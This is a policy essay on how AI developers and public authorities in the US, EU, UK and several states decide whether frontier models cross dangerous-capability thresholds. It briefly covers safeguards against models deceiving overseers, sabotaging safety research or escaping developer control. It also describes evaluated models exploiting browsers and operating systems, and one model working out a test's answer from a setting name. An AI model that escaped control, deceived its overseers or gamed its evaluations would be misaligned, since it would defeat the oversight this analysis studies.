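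Some tests separate GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, more clearly than others. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight, with an attack counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts. The two models did equally well on professional-level hacking puzzles. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High, and it measures consistency with CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 challenges run three times each, the difference is about three runs in 102. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

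Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, recorded success rates for GPT-5.3-Codex of 86% on network attacks and 72% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High in cyber, scored 100% and 80%. Irregular used different agent software for the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that the older model was more dangerous. But anyone with only these results would have had little reason to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as the first High model.

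### The dispute over what High required

The designation soon raised a legal question, because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required at the High level. These safeguards protect against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research.

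The dispute concerns two neighbouring columns of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is High in cyber, with no further condition. The risks column describes a model that escapes OpenAI's controls when it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when a model has both abilities. It acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

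Calvin's reading fits the column on safeguards better, since OpenAI specified one condition there and could have added a second. But a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape, so OpenAI's reading better fits the purpose of the safeguards. Either side could cite a separate table on long-range autonomy, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had designated the model High, so further testing of its cyber ability could not have settled what the designation required.

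OpenAI's interpretation also required deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for the ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously.

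OpenAI's system card contains some evidence for the Midas Project's side. It describes results that suggest improved "long-horizon autonomy" and reports that CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, OpenAI's definition requires enough autonomy to cause severe harm, for example by carrying out a complete cyberattack, including deceiving people where necessary. Searching software for flaws over several days does not meet that definition.

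OpenAI treated uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber ability and its long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out a crossing, but withheld the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could defend the difference by pointing out that the model had passed three cyber tests, while no comparable result existed for autonomy. But that reasoning lets a developer benefit from not having built a test. A rule for handling missing evidence, written before the launch, would have removed that benefit.

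Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not make clear what counts as a violation. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules.

### Declaring a model below a threshold

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because CB-2 requires that a model be able to replace leading specialists, and a model that can't do this could still greatly help a well-resourced team. But Anthropic had to judge how far short Mythos 5 fell, and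 "significant uplift" to such a team sounds close to the risk the threshold was meant to cover.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. It released the model with protective measures against both kinds. Those measures, however, depended on Anthropic's discretion, and another developer that reached the same verdict could have done less.

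Anthropic had prepared for such cases in version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. In explaining the revision, it acknowledged that evaluations may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, so developers may spend a long time in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". The revised policy relies on written Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the evidence and argues how serious the risk is. Making this argument openly is probably more honest than treating a benchmark result as the answer. It also makes the determination harder to reproduce, because another laboratory can only agree or disagree with an argument, whereas it could repeat a test.

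OpenAI relied much more on scores when it declared Astra below Critical in biology. It used four tests in which the model predicts the results of real laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. On the protein test, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. It came closest on a test about the outer shells of viruses used in gene therapy, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

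These thresholds rest on more judgment than the comparison suggests. For three of the four tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says such thresholds are difficult to set. The survey can show what score experts would find worrying, but not that a model with that score would help anyone make a weapon. A different panel might well have chosen 0.5 or 0.7 for the protein test, and Astra would have been below either. For the virus-shell test, OpenAI relied on internal and external expert guidance, and a threshold of 0.5 would have reversed the result.

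OpenAI found that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. On one test, Astra correctly diagnosed 78% of a set of real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, still below the indicative threshold.

### Astra and the Critical threshold in cyber

OpenAI's first Critical designation began as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence "preliminary" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, it stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold.

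Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was weak evidence because Astra may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws during that test.

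The best evidence came from trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had access to the web and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). It broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts realized that this version of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

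A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese as saying that Astra could find and exploit such flaws "across many well-protected systems". OpenAI's detailed account of the expert-led trials covers one browser and one operating system, so the claim about "many" systems also rests on other tests.

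Irregular tested a wider range of targets. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. These results support a Critical designation if "hardened" means widely used software with its normal defenses, but not if it means fully hardened in Irregular's sense. Irregular tested without public internet access, so differences in elicitation may also explain why OpenAI saw attacks that Irregular did not.

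OpenAI's verdict seems reasonable, and the measurements constrained it more than in any of the earlier precautionary cases. Placing Astra below Critical would have required explaining away working attacks on a current browser and operating system. But "many" and "hardened" were still open to interpretation, because OpenAI had not published a list of systems to replace those words.

The September finding also changed little about what OpenAI had to do. On the same day, the company announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run that it had held back over safety concerns. Most of the burden on OpenAI had come from the precaution in August and an earlier security incident, so the finding doesn't show how readily a company would declare a crossing that forced it to stop.

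### What decided each case

| Model and threshold | Verdict | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological and similar weapons | Safeguards without a finding | Anthropic could not rule out a crossing |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Treated as High | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | Treated as High | Three thresholds exceeded, then precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | Not demonstrated | Substitute tests and expert judgment |
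| Claude Mythos 5, CB-2 | Not crossed | Anthropic's overall assessment |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber | Crossed | Trials on real software, benchmarks and experts' interpretation |
| GPT-6 Astra, High in biology | Treated as High | Three of four thresholds exceeded, then precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in biology | Not crossed | All four thresholds missed |
| GPT-6 Astra, High in AI self-improvement | Not crossed | OpenAI's research and engineering tests |

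In these cases, developers used scores more to clear models than to show that models had crossed a threshold. This is to be expected under OpenAI's procedure, which lets the Safety Advisory Group clear a model when its scores are low but calls for wider judgment when they are high. The approach is cautious only if the tests are easier than causing the real harm and bring out the model's full ability.

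The table probably exaggerates the role of judgment, because close cases attract the most attention. OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex on the basis of two tests, and few people noticed. The view that a crossing is a regulatory judgment is more plausible for models near a threshold than for models in general.

Defenders of the measurement reading can also argue that companies rely on judgment because their tests are immature. Engineers can certainly fix some of the faults. One biology test, which OpenAI has now retired, asked models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without telling them how many of the five candidates would. Some early versions of Astra worked out from the name of a software setting that there was only one. Astra scored 0% on this test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the newer model is unlikely to have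 known less. OpenAI's replacement tests use unpublished experimental data, which should make them harder to game. In cyber, less than a month of further testing was enough to replace "cannot rule out" with a finding.

Tests become less useful as models improve. By September, OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its hacking puzzles because models had become too good at them, seven months after it had used them to help classify GPT-5.3-Codex. Each replacement needs a new threshold, and nobody yet knows how well that threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If tests keep needing replacement this quickly, developers may have to rely on judgment about as much as they do now, even though each test is better than the last.

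A good test of long-range autonomy might have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex had it, and a larger trial would have shown more precisely how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan. But better tests would not have settled how many systems count as "many", or whether a condition in one column of OpenAI's table also applies to the next column. OpenAI could settle both questions by editing its framework before the next model arrives.

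If developers make precautionary designations mainly because testing is immature, these designations should become rarer as testing improves, probably sooner in cyber than in biology. Testers can let a model attack a real browser in a closed laboratory and see whether it gets in, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon. OpenAI's biology designation has remained a precaution since July 2025.

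## How public authorities make the determination

### Section 3 of the American order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave US agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the classified benchmark, set the threshold for covered frontier models and design a voluntary framework for developers. Before making a determination, the NSA Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other defense officials. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Developers can also help choose those partners.

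An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. As written, the order places this access after a model has been designated and sets no time limit for the testing that leads to designation.

Journalists and commentators, like the law firms, disagree about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or applying it to a model, and it could mean both. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the NSA sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that the Director makes the final decision on whether a given model crosses it. The position of the phrase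 favours the first reading. So does the duty to consult, since a science adviser can help decide where to set a threshold but has little to add when someone compares a score with a number. But the order has already told three departments to determine the threshold, so the first reading assigns the same job twice. Somebody also has to answer developers who ask about a particular model, which favours the second reading.

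If the Director only sets the threshold, the procedure could work much like a measurement, where staff run the tests and compare the results to a fixed number. But if the Director instead rules on each model, other officials can influence the decision on a specific company's product, perhaps shortly before its launch.

NIST, which specializes in measurement, helps design the process, but the sentence about the determination leaves it off the list of people to consult.

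Designation has few formal consequences. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the label isn't voluntary and that the NSA applies it through a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". He accepted that a developer can still decline to give access. The NSA can hardly test a model before release without the developer's help, so a reluctant developer can probably delay designation but not escape it. Designation can also benefit others, because Section 2 of the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

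### The unpublished framework

The framework met its deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). Some of its scope has come out since. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

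According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large companies have seen the White House's AI review rules, but open-source developers largely have not. In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

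By early December there was still no report that the White House had published the framework. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the big developers discussed a different document on 3 December, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies had signed in September. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the administration had moved in the opposite direction from its June order, towards what the president called "self-policing".

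A secret test can still be a measurement, because a second laboratory with security clearance could run the same tasks on the same model and compare results. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. Hickok acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but she points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials would give two models with the same score the same verdict when they apply the threshold.

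The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observes that export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with published limits such as the bit length of an encryption key and classified methods of assessment. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can't find out its model's success rate on tasks it has never seen the way an engineer can look up a key's length. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen, based on computing power or capability, that would show developers whether they face a review.

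### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

The US government restricted access to frontier models twice in June 2026, before the agencies were due to have a threshold. The dates come mainly from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and from De Mooy, who says the Anthropic shutdown lasted nineteen days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Formal basis |
|---|---|---|
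| 2 June | The president signs Executive Order 14409 | Executive order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and the public loses access | Export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners | Government request |
| About 1 July | The Anthropic shutdown ends | Agreement after negotiation |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Informal approval |
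| 1 August | Agencies reach the deadline for the threshold and framework | Executive order |

Export controls normally restrict transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals. A service open to the public can't easily exclude foreigners, which may explain why Americans lost access too. The Center does not identify the provision the Commerce Department used. If it was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's usual authority, Anthropic would have had little chance to contest the facts in court, because that Act exempts such decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency action.

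The stated reasons give little detail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the Anthropic restriction to security fears. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". De Mooy describes a process with no published criteria or defined timelines. An outside laboratory trying to check the decision would not have known which tasks to run or what score to look for.

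CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little to the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical findings. The decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, but Transformer describes it as in practice the outcome of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

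The commentator Leicht gives more weight to technical evidence in *Locked Down*. He writes that officials accepted the release of Fable 5 after long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The two accounts are compatible, since advisers can fight over a decision and still want to see that a filter works.

In either case, the reversal probably had little to do with a capability threshold. The models' underlying abilities are unlikely to have fallen in nineteen days. Officials may have learned more about those abilities, but on Leicht's account they were mainly deciding whether the safeguards were good enough for deployment. A laboratory could measure how often the filters fail, but somebody would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable for a model with these abilities.

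OpenAI's case involved no formal order. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and the later approval. Since the government published no finding about GPT-5.6, outsiders cannot tell whether officials judged the model too dangerous in June and safe enough in July, or just wanted time to prepare.

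### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that no single step creates one, but that through these steps together the government now determines the standards models must meet, who gets early access and when companies may release them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the same label, but Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation independently came to a similar conclusion. When the president signed the order, it had predicted that a supposedly voluntary programme would become involuntary.

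The White House order rejects both licensing and "overly burdensome regulation", and developers can decline to take part in the framework. Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group the president created in October. He said the government should stay informed while "not holding people back", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His group is nonetheless considering mandatory incident reporting.

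Both descriptions are accurate about different things. The order creates no licence, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic without using it. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch because officials asked it to. The Center infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival. It can't prove the motive, but the inference is plausible, and a company is more likely to comply with a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product offline. Two cases in one summer are not much evidence of a permanent system, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

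In one respect, "licensing" makes the process sound more orderly than it was. A medicines regulator has a legal standard to apply, but the Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for AI models. Even if the June restrictions were well informed, they didn't apply a stated standard, so they are hard to describe as regulatory judgments and even harder to describe as measurements. They were closer to emergency decisions, which can be right but give no indication of how the next model will be treated.

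### CAISI's legal position

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026, Fall called "rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Measurement is one part of a determination, and CAISI has no power over the rest. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally obliged to listen to it.

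CAISI has also lost much of its public role. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and Transformer reports that publication stopped that month. CAISI's agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the government already had discretion over what CAISI published.

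By November, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more influence over decisions would help only if the test results still reached decision-makers unchanged, which is hard to verify when CAISSI publishes nothing.

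### Two routes in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a published procedure for deciding a different question, namely which models count as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. The classification applies to the model. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act treats a model, essentially a set of weights, as a component of an AI system, and that the duties for the two differ widely.

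Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

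where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the limit. One with 100 billion parameters and the same data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ and stay below it.

Article 52 requires the provider, usually the developer, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The model stays in the stricter class unless these arguments persuade the Commission, so the burden is on the provider.

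On the second route, the Commission designates a model by decision, even if it is below the computing limit. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90 lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for classification, or that it poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union. The Commission then considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include:

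- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing power
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach, with a high impact on the market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
- the number of registered end-users.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

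The computing presumption is the closest any of these authorities comes to a measurement. The quantity and the limit are public, and two auditors with the same training records should get similar figures. But they would be measuring the computing used to train the model, which is only a rough guide to what it can do. Developers who find more efficient methods can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and the limit stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission amends it.

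Designation is much closer to a regulatory judgment than to a measurement. Annex XIII doesn't weight its criteria, so two competent bodies could disagree about whether to designate a model with modest benchmark scores and a very large number of users. Compared with the American decisions in June, though, designation has public criteria, a named decision-maker and a way to challenge the outcome.

Neither route establishes that a model has a specific dangerous capability. A model could qualify because it is large and widely used, even if it gives no useful help to someone making a weapon. A specialized biology model might give dangerous help but fall outside the class because it isn't general-purpose. Classification works more like the public screen that De Mooy suggests, identifying providers that must evaluate their models and manage the risks.

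The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025, describes how providers can meet those duties. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Providers write their own risk tiers, choose most of the tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but in many cases they must involve independent external evaluators. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. So for dangerous capabilities, the provider makes the determination and a public authority can check it afterwards.

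### The UK institute's dependence on access

The UK's AI Security Institute tests many of the same models as CAISI and has no regulatory powers either. Its budget is six to eight times CAISI's, probably depending on whether a loan to CAISI is counted. According to Transformer, it also has more influence, because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and its technology chief advises the prime minister. Developers' safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute can persuade a company to fix a weakness, but it can't establish in law that a model has crossed a threshold.

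The institute tests models before release only when developers let it, and some have recently withheld models. Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

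Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that is true, the US government reviews models before release more regularly than the voluntary framework suggests, which supports the critics who call this review licensing.

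The request also affects whether anyone can reproduce a determination. A second laboratory needs access to the same model, ideally before the launch, while its findings can still change what happens. If the first government to test a model also influences when others may test it, the second test may come too late. White House officials want this order of testing so that they can secure American systems before they share the models with partners. A short delay would serve that purpose and still leave time for an independent test.

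### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have left the determination largely to developers. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains which thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk.

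In SB 53, the California legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It left developers to determine, through their own threat models, how capable a model must be to create such a risk. A court can then ask whether a company followed its published framework, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the law sets no capability threshold for the court to apply.

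New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. It creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois goes further and requires audits of developers from 2028. Auditors can check fairly easily whether a company ran the tests it promised and recorded the results correctly. They would find it much harder to judge whether the company set the threshold in the right place, unless the law or a shared standard gives them something to compare it with.

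### Who sets the line, tests, rules and reviews

In the table, "rules" means making the decision that has formal effect, even if that decision is about access or general capability instead of a specific danger.

| Arrangement | Sets the line | Tests | Rules | Can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Order 14409 | NSA Director, with three departments | Agencies, through a classified benchmark | NSA Director, on one reading | No review procedure in the order |
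| US, June 2026 export controls | No published line | CAISI, apparently with little influence | Commerce Department | Courts, probably within narrow limits |
| EU, computing presumption | Legislators, with amendments by the Commission | Provider calculates its training compute | The law presumes, and the Commission decides objections | EU courts |
| EU, designation | Annex XIII criteria, with no fixed weights | Commission, with help from the scientific panel | Commission | Commission after six months, and EU courts |
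| EU, dangerous capabilities under the Code | Provider | Provider, often with external evaluators | Provider | AI Office and Commission |
| UK | Developer | AI Security Institute, if given access | Developer | No body with power to overturn the verdict |
| California | Legislature for the harm, developer for the capability | Developer | Developer | Attorney General and courts, on compliance |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer | Developer | Developer | State authorities, on compliance |
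| Illinois | Developer | Developer | Developer | Auditors, from 2028 |

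## Which institution should decide under each answer

If a crossing is a measurement, almost any competent body can run the test, and a law can set the consequences of the result in advance. If it is a judgment, the choice of institution matters a great deal, because that institution has to give reasons and answer for the outcome. If it is a series of measurements and judgments, one body can do the testing and another can make the judgments. Regulators outside AI already run systems of each kind.

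### A measured limit for drivers

The British drink-driving limit comes close to a pure measurement. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* makes it an offence to drive with more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, 80 milligrams in 100 millilitres of blood or 107 milligrams in 100 millilitres of urine. Prosecutors don't have to show that the driver was drunk. A conviction for driving over the limit brings a ban unless the court finds special reasons not to impose one.

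Legislators also settled the kind of details that AI testers still argue about. Police take two breath samples and use the lower reading. Courts assume the driver had at least as much alcohol while driving as in the sample. Breath has its own limit, so nobody has to convert a breath reading into a blood level. The two limits are equivalent only if blood holds about 2,300 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath (80,000 ÷ 35). The true ratio varies from person to person, so a driver could be over one limit and under the other.

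Officials kept some discretion for readings close to the limit. The Home Office (1983) told courts that the new breath machines would check their own calibration before and after each suspect's samples. A machine passed if it read a simulated breath of 35 micrograms as between 32 and 38. A passing machine could therefore read three micrograms too high, so police would not proceed against anyone with a result below 40. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance still uses that figure. This guard band in the driver's favour appears in a government circular rather than in the Act.

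In December 2014, Scotland lowered its breath limit to 22 micrograms and its chief prosecutor withdrew its margin of error, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014). Prosecutors there still use discretion in borderline cases. A driver with a reading of 24 can now face prosecution in Scotland, while one with a reading of 39 in England will not, although both machines measure the same quantity. The Independent's *Drivers warned not to drink at all* reports that the government has since proposed cutting the limit in England and Wales to 22.

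Even this carefully defined measurand had a gap. In the High Court's *Zafar v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), a doctor who had given readings of 79 and 75 argued that heartburn had brought alcohol up from his stomach into his mouth. The machine's designers had meant it to measure air from deep in the lungs and to reject samples with alcohol from the mouth, but an expert who had tested that particular machine graded it "very poor". The court ruled that "breath" in the Act means everything a person exhales, so the source of the alcohol made no difference. It added that the method officials choose for measuring breath doesn't determine what Parliament meant by the word. Judges thus completed the definition 16 years after Parliament passed the Act, whereas OpenAI itself decided what "many" and "hardened" meant when its threshold left them open.

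Parliament also kept a vaguer offence, driving while unfit through drink or drugs. Prosecutors can use it against a driver whose drug level is below the limit if they have enough evidence of impairment. An AI law could likewise impose automatic duties on any model that scores above a set threshold and include a separate power to restrict a model that scores below it but seems dangerous for other reasons. Using that power would require judgment, so it would need safeguards such as written reasons and an appeal.

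The breath-alcohol limit works because decades of crash data link alcohol to accidents and because alcohol doesn't change. Nobody has comparable data linking scores on intrusion tasks to successful attacks, and AI tests can become too easy within months. A legislature that wrote an AI score into law would have to revise it far more often than Parliament has revised the breath-alcohol limit.

### A judged certificate for aircraft

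Aircraft certification relies much more on judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new design when it finds that the design meets its safety standards. Many of those standards involve numbers and tests, but someone also has to judge whether the manufacturer considered the right failures and made sensible assumptions about how pilots would respond. The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to do all this itself, so it authorizes some of the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf.

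The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both accidents involved MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter a false activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

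Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, so the authority responsible for the judgment lacked information it needed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) pointed to inherent conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

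Retesting did not fully solve the problem. When Boeing sought to return the plane to service, the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. Reaction time is measurable, and it was central to the original mistake, but tests influenced by the manufacturer are a poor check on its work.

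An AI regulator with the final say could easily end up in the FAA's position if most of its evidence came from a developer's own risk report. To avoid this, it would need staff who could find bad assumptions in the report and the power to order tests the developer had not thought of or did not want.

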